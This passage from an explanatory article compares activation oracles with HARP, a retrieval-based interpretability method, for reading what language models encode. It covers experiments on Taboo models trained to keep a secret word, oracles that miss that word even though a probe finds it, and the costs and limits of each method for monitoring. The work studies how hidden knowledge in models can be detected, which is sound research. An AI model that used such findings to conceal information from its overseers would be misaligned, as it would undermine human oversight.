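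But oracles sometimes find information that isn't in the text. Given 50 activations, the oracle in Bauer and colleagues' test explained changes of mind better than the original model did from the full text. The invented biographies are another example, although HARP might also do well on them, because if training had moved the activations for a person's name towards those for "pizza", a search could return texts about pizza.

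The idea of a lossy database also doesn't explain a result in Bersia and Gaintseva's *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). They trained oracles on activations from Taboo models, expecting each oracle to become especially good at finding its own model's secret word. For one group of models, an oracle trained on the original model found the word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret found it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on models with the same secret only 35 per cent. A simple probe could still recover the word from inside the oracle, so the information was present but didn't reach the answer.

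Compression alone would not single out the one concept present throughout training. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a signal present in every training example because that signal does not help predict the right answer. A database built from a Taboo model's own activations could also miss such a signal, because subtracting the mean would remove much of what the secret word adds to all of them.

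### Cost and missing directions

HARP takes less computation to set up than the oracle but more to answer each question. Building the database takes one run of Gemma over 26 million tokens, while the oracle trains on about 65 million, and training needs more computation per token. However, training the oracle takes only 12 GPU hours, and HARP's database fills 186 gigabytes for a single layer. The oracle answers a question with one prompt, while HARP may call a language model up to 25 times. HARP is therefore better suited to studying a few activations closely than to monitoring a model as it runs.

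HARP can also find only what averages, differences and small subspaces can express. If the activations with a concept and those without it have the same average, the difference between the means is zero, and HARP's tool returns an error. Removing the whole subspace they span would remove the concept and everything else in that subspace. Balasubramanian and Feizi acknowledge this limit and add that HARP can't follow a computation that takes several layers. They tested it only on versions of Gemma-2-9B, at layers 31 and 32, so it is unknown whether the same preparation works for other models or at earlier layers of this one.
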